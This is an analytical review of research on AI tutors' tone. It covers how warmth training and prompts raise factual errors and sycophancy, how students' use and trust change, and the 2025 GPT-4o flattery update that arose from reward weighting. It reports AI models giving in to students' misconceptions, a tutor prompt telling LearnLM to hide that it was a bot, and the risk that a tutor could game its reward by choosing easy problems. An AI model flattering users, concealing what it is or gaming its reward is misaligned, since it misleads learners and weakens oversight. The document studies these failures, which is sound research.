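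LearnLM's friendly prompt called for "a creative variety of emojis" and offered model phrases such as "Amazing work". It also included an instruction to hide that LearnLM was a bot, and students saw the same screen whether a person or LearnLM was writing. The students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI. A visible label, of the kind Morris and Maes tested, is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between LearnLM and the human tutors.

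The supervisors' edits show what experienced teachers thought of the tone. When they changed more than a character or two, they often slowed down or cut short the questioning so that it wouldn't exasperate the student, which was the purpose of 44.3 percent of all edits. Another 19.5 percent, affecting about one message in twenty, adjusted the persona or tone. Supervisors deleted emojis, which one said came across as "a bit fake", and added personal touches, such as greeting a student they had helped before. These changes made some messages less effusive and others more personal, so they don't test more warmth against less.

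Tone could still affect learning indirectly. A student might accept hints in place of answers from a friendly tutor but abandon a cold one and look for the answer elsewhere. Students in the Turkish trial couldn't do this because staff kept them from opening other websites. At home, where students can switch to another chatbot, a tutor has to hold their attention as well as teach them.

### How use changes over weeks and months

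If students were becoming dependent on a tutor, we would expect them to use it more over time. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) reports how 309 students used an AI tutor during a 15-week cybersecurity course at an American university. The students sent 142,526 messages while working on challenges such as breaking into a deliberately insecure website. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, had access to the student's latest file and recent commands, and was instructed to guide by asking questions.

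Use of the tutor did not keep growing. In the table below, the second column comes from the paper. The third is the number of conversations divided by both the number of challenges and the number of participants, which works because the researchers counted at most one conversation per student for each challenge.

| Module, in course order | Used the tutor at least once | Average share using it on each challenge |
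|---|---|---|
| 1. Linux | 83% | 15% |
| 4. Web security | 84% | 34% |
| 6. Network security | 87% | 35% |
| 7. Cryptography | 75% | 20% |
| 8. Reverse engineering | 68% | 12% |
| 9. Binary security | 59% | 14% |

Use of the tutor per challenge more than doubled by the middle of the course, then fell back to about its starting level. This pattern doesn't fit a steadily growing habit, but the fall doesn't show that students had become independent. In a survey, students said that the tutor became less useful as the material got harder. Some may also have skipped the last challenges or moved to a better chatbot. The course rules prohibited other AI tools, but Tompkins and colleagues couldn't check whether students obeyed. The study included only those of the course's 720 students who had used the tutor at least once and completed the survey, so the records overstate its popularity.

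Only 3.5 percent of messages asked outright for a solution, which compares well with the Turkish figures, but students can hand over a good deal of work in other ways. Another 23.4 percent of messages asked for help with debugging, and 12.2 percent contained only pasted code or output. The tutor also had no solutions to give and usually refused such requests, so students had little reason to keep asking. They may behave differently with a general-purpose assistant. According to the think tank FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to obtain answers.

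The researchers used a statistical model to sort the longer conversations into two styles. In "reactive" conversations, students tended to start out confused and kept submitting code and errors for the tutor to interpret. In "proactive" ones, they asked specific questions and checked their own attempts. Students asked for the solution in 25.8 percent of the reactive conversations and 11.8 percent of the proactive ones. They completed more of the challenges they discussed proactively, and the gap grew from under 1 percent in introductory material to 14.3 percent in the most advanced. But the proactive style may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of success, because students who understand a challenge can ask better questions about it and are more likely to solve it anyway.

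Younger children often didn't use an AI tutor enough to become dependent on it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. Pupils in the control groups had scheduled time to use the tutor on their own, and the provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week.

| | District A (grades 1–5, after school) | District B (grades 1–3, in school) |
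|---|---|---|
| Control pupils who ever used the tutor | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average weekly use, control group | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a human helper | About 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |

The human helpers, who were after-school staff in one district and older pupils in the other, gave no reading lessons. They spent part of each session on a check-in and a reflection, which left less time for the software, yet the pupils they helped used it more. Those pupils read 71 percent more stories per week in District A and 80 percent more in District B. Their reading scores didn't improve, which is unsurprising because the extra use totaled less than two hours over the whole study.

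The helpers' friendliness may have made the pupils want to take part. But the helpers also fixed technical problems and could see who wasn't working, so the trials don't show how much of the increase came from warmth. A friendly chatbot might not be able to replace them, since a six-year-old can ignore a chatbot more easily than an adult in the room.

Among pupils without a helper, higher achievers were more likely to use the tutor. For many of the others, losing interest in the tutor was a more immediate problem than becoming too absorbed in it. A warmer manner might help hold their attention but also increase overreliance among students who already use AI every day.

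### Repeated exposure and growing trust

The cybersecurity records show what students did but not how they felt about the tutor. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes daily in a preregistered experiment on relationship advice. For five days, 992 adults had one conversation a day with a chatbot, lasting 15 to 20 minutes. The chatbot had no information about people in one group, had information from earlier conversations with those in another, and had a summary of the third group's answers to a long personal questionnaire.

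As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. On the questionnaire scales, closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session and willingness to take advice by about 0.08. Tailoring did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or speed up the rise in closeness. At the first session, people with a tailored chatbot were less willing to take its advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know a stranger may feel presumptuous. However, the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalize must have put people off in some other way.

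The study lacked a group that used no AI, which makes the changes over time harder to interpret. Repeated conversations may have increased trust, or people may have given higher ratings as they got used to the questionnaire. The analysis also left out the roughly 10 percent who dropped out, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less. If the increase is real, a student who sees the same tutor every week could come to trust it more whatever its style, since the increase occurred even with the chatbot that had no information about its user. A single-session experiment on overreliance would not detect this effect.

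The researchers tested overreliance only once, after the final conversation. Participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People with tailored chatbots accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the other participants did. Without a test on the first day, the study can't show whether five days of conversation made all three groups less critical.

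A 2025 trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, compared text and voice chatbots over four weeks. It concerned psychosocial effects such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Teachers worry about a different kind of dependence, in which a student can't solve problems without the chatbot, and either kind can occur without the other.

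## What training a model to sound warm does to its accuracy

Yazan and colleagues fixed their chatbots' answers in advance, but a developer who fine-tunes a model to sound warm can't. Fine-tuning adjusts the same numerical settings that the model uses to answer questions, so changing the model's tone may also change the facts it gives.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to sound warm, and is the most thorough test so far.

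### Five models and their warmer versions

The researchers took 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. They balanced the selection across factual, technical, creative and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with empathy, informal wording, words like "we", and language that validates the user. The researchers instructed it to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same.

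The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of various sizes (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b) on these conversations. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they used a program that estimates whether text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned versions warmer.

Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests:

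| Test | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a model asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original version replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version suggested exploring the question together and added, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape from Berlin in 1945".

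### How large the loss was

After adjustment for differences between models and tests, the average rise in errors was 7.43 points. The researchers also added sentences to the questions, in which the user mentioned a feeling, commented on their relationship with the chatbot, or suggested a wrong answer. The gap between warm and original models depended on what the user had added:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
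|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, "+10 to +30 percentage points". The paper doesn't show how that range was calculated, and most of the averages above fall below it or barely reach it. The larger numbers appear only for single models under particular conditions. In the paper's charts, Qwen-32b loses 20 points or more in its worst cases, while GPT-4o loses about 6 at most. The abstract's range therefore describes the bad cases, and 7.43 points is the better estimate for an ordinary question.

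Even that figure depends on how often the original model is wrong. The underlying estimate is that warmth training multiplies the odds of an error by

e^0.4266 ≈ 1.53

which would raise an error rate of 35 percent to 45 percent, but a rate of 4 percent only to 6 percent. A current model that gets 1 percent of school questions wrong would go to about 1.5 percent. This could be too optimistic, because the relative increase was largest on the tests where the original models made the fewest errors.

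### What the controls rule out

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The only exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities whatever style it teaches, but these results suggest that this didn't happen to the larger models. They apparently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably when they answered freely.

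Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below those of the original models to 3 points above, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79 percent of the comparisons. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran this control on two models in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o.

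Comparing the warm models with the cold ones doesn't show how much of the difference comes from warmth, though, because a direct style might itself improve accuracy. Separating the two effects would require a third set of models trained on the original replies.

The researchers also tested three models without fine-tuning, asking for warmth in the system prompt instead. The accuracy losses were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but they reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief. Many AI tutors get their manner from a system prompt, so this result may matter more to their developers than the fine-tuning result.

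### The discouraged student with a wrong answer

Students often ask a tutor whether their answer is right. A student who writes "I think the answer is X, but I'm hopeless at this" when X is wrong expresses both a false belief and sadness, the two additions that widened the gap most. The gap for this student may be larger than the 12.1 points in the table, because that figure averages over happiness, anger and sadness, and only sadness widened the gap significantly by itself.

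The experiment was less natural than this example because the researchers took the emotional sentences from a short list and attached them to questions at random. A user might feel down about life in general and then ask a trivia question. A student is more likely to be discouraged by the problem itself, which a tutor can help with.

Models' answers shift toward the student's even without warmth training. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student mentioned an answer while asking for help. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, fell by as much as 15 percent when the student's answer was wrong and rose by up to 14.7 percent when it was right. Accuracy changed much less in full-sized models.

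Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in longer exchanges. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, the student pushed back, and the tutor replied again. In about 14 percent of the second replies, the tutor endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction. The two models had different weaknesses:

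| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Cited their notes or teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Used advanced jargon out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

These replies are hard to grade because warmly correcting a user can look much like warmly giving in. The same two models served as graders, and GPT-5.2 didn't flag any of its own replies as sycophantic. The graders disagreed on 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed those and judged 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both graders had passed and judged 10 of them sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the true rate of sycophantic replies is closer to 23 percent than 14 percent.

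Ibrahim and colleagues also relied on automated grading. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the training replies and mark the answers, and it was also one of the models they tested. Their questions had definite answers, which makes marking easier, and they compared 235 of the marks on the main tests with human judgements. But they checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making them warmer, the models trained on those replies learned to do the same.

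### Warmth or the training itself

In October 2026, a second team disputed the conclusion. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied the missing control by training models on the shared ChatGPT conversations with their replies unchanged. They used 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the first study, and three models with about 8 billion settings each. The table averages their results over the three models:

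| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the unchanged replies lowered exam scores as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that scores fell because the training conversations differ so much from exam questions.

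This is a serious challenge, but there are reasons not to treat it as a refutation. If the conversations did the harm, the cold models in the first study should also have become less accurate, and they didn't. Shi and colleagues also used only small models, and in the first study only the smallest model showed general damage.

The two studies also used different test formats. Shi and colleagues asked the falsehood and medical questions as multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer freely and found that warm training had little effect on a multiple-choice exam. Only the trivia questions were open-ended in both studies. On the trivia questions, warm training lowered the accuracy of two of the small models by 4 points more than training on unchanged replies did, and lowered the accuracy of the third by 9 points less.

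The newer study also provides little evidence about how warmth training affects a model's response to students who suggest a wrong answer. In its sycophancy test, models chose between fixed options, and all three sided with the user about 95 percent of the time before any training, which left little room for warmth to increase the rate.

The two studies together suggest that fine-tuning itself causes much of the loss of accuracy in small models, and that warmth adds to the loss when a model answers freely. The first study used models from 2024. No one seems to have repeated it on the larger models that came out in 2026, comparing cold, warm and unchanged replies.

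Neither study involved learners, so neither shows whether the extra errors would affect what anyone believes. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot, so training a model to sound warm could both increase its errors and make people more likely to accept them.

### Where the agreement comes from

The warm training replies were both friendly and validating, and either quality could have led the models to agree with users. Developers need to know which one did, because a tutor can have one without the other.

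Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, separated the two to some extent. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The model talked with simulated users and was scored on how good each user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half.

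They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. With each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model told 3 to 4 percent more of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. With no such users, the rate stayed at about 35 percent, close to where it started.

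The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart, but it sided with both more often. Asking for honesty made little difference. Training raised the share of at-fault posters the model sided with by 13 points when they made no request, and by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong. If a company trained a tutor on students' satisfaction, the preferences of students who want reassurance could make the tutor less likely to correct the others, even when they ask for it.

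Scores on a standard empathy test showed no clear pattern across the trained versions, so the model trained without validation-seekers may not have become much warmer. The results therefore do not establish that this training produced a model that was both warm and honest. The posts also called for moral judgements, whereas a tutor mostly deals with facts.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the source of models' agreement with users at three stages of development. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They started with preference data, the records of which of two replies people liked better, which developers use to train assistants. A common theory is that models learn flattery from this data because people prefer to be flattered. In three large datasets,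 people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5, 8.6 and 10.6 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right.

Next the researchers studied automated judges, models that many developers now use to score another model's replies against written criteria. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases when the criteria favoured these values and in 36.9 percent when they favoured the opposite. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

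The three-point effect is modest, given that the values were chosen to produce one, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But the gap was still growing when training stopped, and a developer who asks for a "supportive" tutor could unknowingly introduce values that produce such a gap.

### Tailoring and the assistant's role

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested tailoring, the third stage, by giving 14 models a paragraph about the user, followed by a message in which the user made a doubtful claim. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the message. A tutor that stores notes on each student may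 therefore do better to leave them out when it marks an answer.

The effect seems to depend on what the assistant is doing. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), nine models answered the same messages with and without a user profile. A judge model compared each pair of replies, so a score of 50 percent means the profile made no difference.

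| Setting | What the judge looked for | Share of pairs in which the tailored reply showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

When giving advice, the models became more comforting and more willing to question how the user saw the problem. They also conceded more readily in debates. The profile had no systematic effect on their answers to factual questions.

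The advice experiment and the Meta study tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Kelley and Riedl cut each request for advice down to a bare question and added a random profile, which gave the model something specific to discuss, such as a personality trait that might be causing the problem. In the Meta study, each message contained a claim the model could endorse, and the profile belonged to the person making it. A student defending a wrong answer is more like the situations in the Meta study and the debates than the requests for advice, though Kelley and Riedl did not test the role of teacher.

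Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users who wanted agreement with an opinion. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed more often. But most models agreed less in character than as plain assistants. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed with 36 percent of opinions as a plain assistant and an average of 5 percent in character. A friendly persona may therefore make a model more sycophantic than a stern persona would, but less sycophantic than it would be with no persona.

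### Keeping the warmth and the accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

Shi and colleagues matched the tone of the answers to the task. They wrote 4,803 training examples with direct maths answers, firm replies to users seeking agreement, professional medical answers, and warmth only for emotional support. A second set answered the same questions warmly throughout. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm versions lost between 9 and 23 points. The mixed-tone versions did better in all three models, and one of them gained 20 points. But the mixed-tone examples also trained the models to stay firm with users seeking agreement, so varying the tone may not explain all of the difference.

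This solution is also an imperfect fit for tutoring, because a discouraged student with a maths problem needs a direct answer and some support in the same reply. Shi and colleagues chose the tone by subject rather than for each message.

The evidence for prompts is better and comes from recent models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. They scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which they defined as ignoring or distorting what the user had shared, or overriding the user's choices. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 percent of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers favoured scenarios in which one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

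A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made them colder. For four of the models, the researchers also wrote a balanced prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. Two of the four show the pattern:

| Share of conversations failed | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
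| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced prompt removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models without making them colder. The accuracy prompt removed more, so some of the trade-off remained. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the balanced prompt by hand until it did well on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. Ninety-four percent of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a developer who tests a tutor with single questions would miss most of them.

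## Designing and testing a tutor's persona

Developers have to choose a tutor's manner while experiments still give conflicting results about which one is best. Some developers, and at least one government department, have published the rules they want an AI to follow.

### Rules from developers and a government department

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) allowed the model to empathize with a user's reasons for a mistaken view, but the facts in its answer were not to change with how the user asked. OpenAI also ruled out white lies that make someone feel better.

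In October 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec on five values. The model should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people make their own decisions, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. Users can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear that perspective.

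Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI also cut back its passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which are more than style. The objection for a tutor is different, because a style that follows students' preferences may not be the one that teaches best. Those preferences can be a poor guide to learning, as they were in the Czech experiment with the lightning lesson.

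Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that mostly explains why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The two approaches require different tests, because a tester can check a single reply against a rule about facts but needs many conversations to judge character.

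The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets much stricter standards for AI products in English schools and colleges. Products should not imply that they have emotions, consciousness or personhood. They should avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, and statements such as "I think", except in a short role play with a teaching purpose. The department classes flattery and unjustified confidence as manipulation.

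Other standards concern pupils' thinking. A product should start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should report to teachers when pupils offload their thinking, for example by pasting text into an answer box, and have time limits that pupils can't bypass. The minister said in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that the standards prevent AI from substituting for cognitive development.

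| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Department for Education, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Style adapts to what people prefer | No flattery, and nothing that suggests the product is a person |
| Honesty | Truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of | No deception or unjustified confidence |
| Independence | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Hints first, full solutions only after a genuine attempt, and limits on time |

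The department's rules on tone still allow a tutor to address the pupil as "you", as in "your diaphragm moves down". They don't allow "I would convert the units", and "Let's convert the units" is borderline because it makes the software a participant. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* describes a collection of examples that the department is preparing with Oxford researchers, which may help developers with such cases. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards.

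The ban on "I think" conflicts with the 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI recommended the phrase as a natural way to express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between first-person and impersonal expressions of uncertainty, so the ban should do little harm if developers reword these expressions instead of deleting them.

A deeper disagreement is over who decides how much help a student gets. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that substitutes its own judgement for the user's. If a student asks for a full solution the night before a deadline, a model that avoids both could point out what the student would miss by not working through the problem, then let the student choose. The department takes that choice away from pupils by default. The Turkish trial supports the department's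 approach for schoolwork, because students who used the unrestricted chatbot learned less without realizing it. The case for that approach is weaker for an adult who only needs a problem solved.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, even though the company's rules already discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' rules, cites the update as an example of the gap between those rules and how models behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened.

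During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several things, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the main measure but 3 points higher on user ratings. If ratings have half the weight of the main measure, the flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower overall (2 − 1.5). If the two have equal weight, it scores 1 point higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

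OpenAI's tests of the new version before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The release finished on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

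OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removed only the new ratings score. It is therefore uncertain how much that score contributed to the problem. It is clearer that the tests failed, and this matters for tutors. Students may rate a tutor higher because it teaches better or because it flatters them, so a company that compares two versions by ratings alone can't tell why one scored higher. The company also needs to test the final combination of changes, since OpenAI's changes had each looked beneficial separately.

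OpenAI now treats problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release. But the company has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the latest Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Direct address without praise

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* notes that current tutors tend to rely on a language model's default behaviour, often with only a well-written prompt added. Many therefore have a conversational style that another company chose for general use.

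A developer could remove praise and validation but keep "you" and "your", wording that has often improved transfer in short lessons. Validating replies may train a model to agree with mistakes.

But some students need encouragement to keep working with a tutor, however accurate it is. According to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, good human tutors keep students motivated by pointing out small successes, and in one study students completed more problems when they had a better rapport with a peer tutor. Cause and effect could run in either direction, because solving problems together may also build rapport.

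The developer can keep some of the encouragement by tying it to the student's work. Suppose a student solving 3*x* − 6 = 15 subtracts 6 from the right side instead of adding it, gets *x* = 3, and writes "I'm hopeless at this." A validating tutor might reply, "You're not hopeless at all! You're so close." A more useful reply would be, "3 isn't the solution, but dividing by 3 was the right last step. What could you do to both sides to remove the −6?" This makes the error clear, credits the correct step, and leaves the next one to the student. The developer would need an experiment to learn whether it motivates discouraged students as much as general praise does.

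### When to give a hint

A developer could also choose one plain, friendly tone for everyone and focus on the timing of hints. In the Turkish trial, a tutor that gave guarded hints avoided the harm that unrestricted answers caused, whereas most of the evidence that tone has an effect comes from short experiments. According to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, expert tutors start with an indirect cue, and if the student is still stuck, they do the part that is too hard and leave the rest to the student.

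Reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this if the developer chose a suitable score. The developer could score a hint by whether the student solved the next similar problem without help, rather than by whether the student liked the hint. A single correct answer may be luck, so this would take data from many students. The developer would also have to keep the tutor from choosing the next problem, or the tutor could improve its score by choosing easy ones.

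The main argument against withholding answers is that students may get frustrated and leave. Experienced supervisors often cut short LearnLM's questioning for this reason. Some assistants have a study mode that guides students instead of answering directly, but it does little good if students can turn it off whenever they want an answer. The Department for Education expects products to make this harder or require a teacher's approval. These measures can't stop a student from opening a different chatbot at home, or from typing nonsense when asked to attempt an answer.

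Hints also have to be correct. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* cites a study in which experts discarded between 25 and 47 percent of GPT-3.5's hints. Current models are far more accurate, but wrong hints are particularly hard for beginners to recognize.

### Politeness and prior knowledge

McLaren and colleagues' laboratory study suggested that polite hints help beginners but may not help better-prepared students. A tutor could tell these students apart with knowledge tracing, an older technique that uses a student's answers to estimate which skills they have mastered. The tutor might then give a beginner the hint "Let's convert the units" and a better-prepared student the hint "Convert the units".

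The evidence is too weak to make this a priority, because the classroom study did not confirm the benefit for beginners. The tutor's estimates would also sometimes be wrong, so it might be blunt with a student who is already struggling. If polite wording makes corrections less clear, beginners would be the ones who missed them.

A developer who adapts a tutor's style to the learner should vary only the phrasing and keep the judgement of the work the same. To check this, a tester could submit the same mistake once as a supposed beginner and once as a supposed expert, and see whether the tutor points it out both times. OpenAI (2025) used a similar check for fairness, in which the model has to give the same score to identical proofs submitted by Mike and Maria.

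### System prompt or fine-tuning

A system prompt is usually a better place to start than fine-tuning. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, prompting for warmth reduced accuracy less consistently than fine-tuning for it, although some of the losses were still large. A prompt is also easier to correct. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night, but restoring the earlier model took until Tuesday.

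Fine-tuning may be worthwhile if prompts can't reliably produce the right behaviour, for example if the tutor keeps giving in when students argue. The developer would then need to compare the new model with one trained on the same conversations without the change in tone, because fine-tuning itself may cause some of the new model's errors.

With either method, the tests should include long conversations in which a discouraged student defends a wrong answer. They should also cover the subjects the tutor will teach, since sycophancy varies by topic. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 38 percent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two topics as exceptions, so a tutor with a low overall rate could still be sycophantic much more often in one subject.

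### How errors and acceptance could combine

Warmth could do harm in two ways at once, by increasing a tutor's errors and by making students more likely to accept them. Suppose a neutral tutor gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and students accept 35 percent of its errors. They would accept

20 × 0.35 = 7 wrong answers

Now suppose warmth training raises the error rate by the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found, to 27.4 percent, and acceptance of errors rises to 53 percent, as it did for a typical participant in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Students would accept

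27.4 × 0.53 ≈ 14.5 wrong answers

The number roughly doubles. The extra errors alone would raise it to 9.6, and the extra acceptance alone would raise it to 10.6.

Warmth may also lead students to accept more right answers. The next table includes this effect, using the 75 and 85 percent acceptance rates from the same experiment. It also shows a tutor that makes far fewer mistakes, assuming that warmth training multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor.

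| Per 100 answers | Neutral tutor | Warm tutor |
|---|---|---|
| **Error-prone model:** wrong answers given | 20 | 27.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 14.5 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 62 |
| **Accurate model:** wrong answers given | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Right answers accepted | 74 | 84 |

With the error-prone model, warmth leads users to accept more than seven additional wrong answers and only about two additional right ones, whereas with the accurate model it leads them to accept about ten additional right answers and less than half an additional wrong one.

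These figures show how the two effects multiply, but they aren't an estimate of the harm from any real tutor. The error rates come from models answering test questions with no users present, while the acceptance rates come from people answering trivia questions with a different model. The calculation also uses the typical participant's rise in acceptance, which was larger than the average across all participants. The errors may also be of different kinds. If a warm tutor's extra errors mostly consist of agreeing with a student's own wrong answer, the student might accept nearly all of them.

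### An experiment on tone, errors and learning

One experiment could measure these effects in the same learners. Volunteers would study an unfamiliar subject, such as introductory statistics, with an AI tutor for six weeks. The researchers would randomly assign them to four groups:

| | All answers correct | Some planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Warm tone** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

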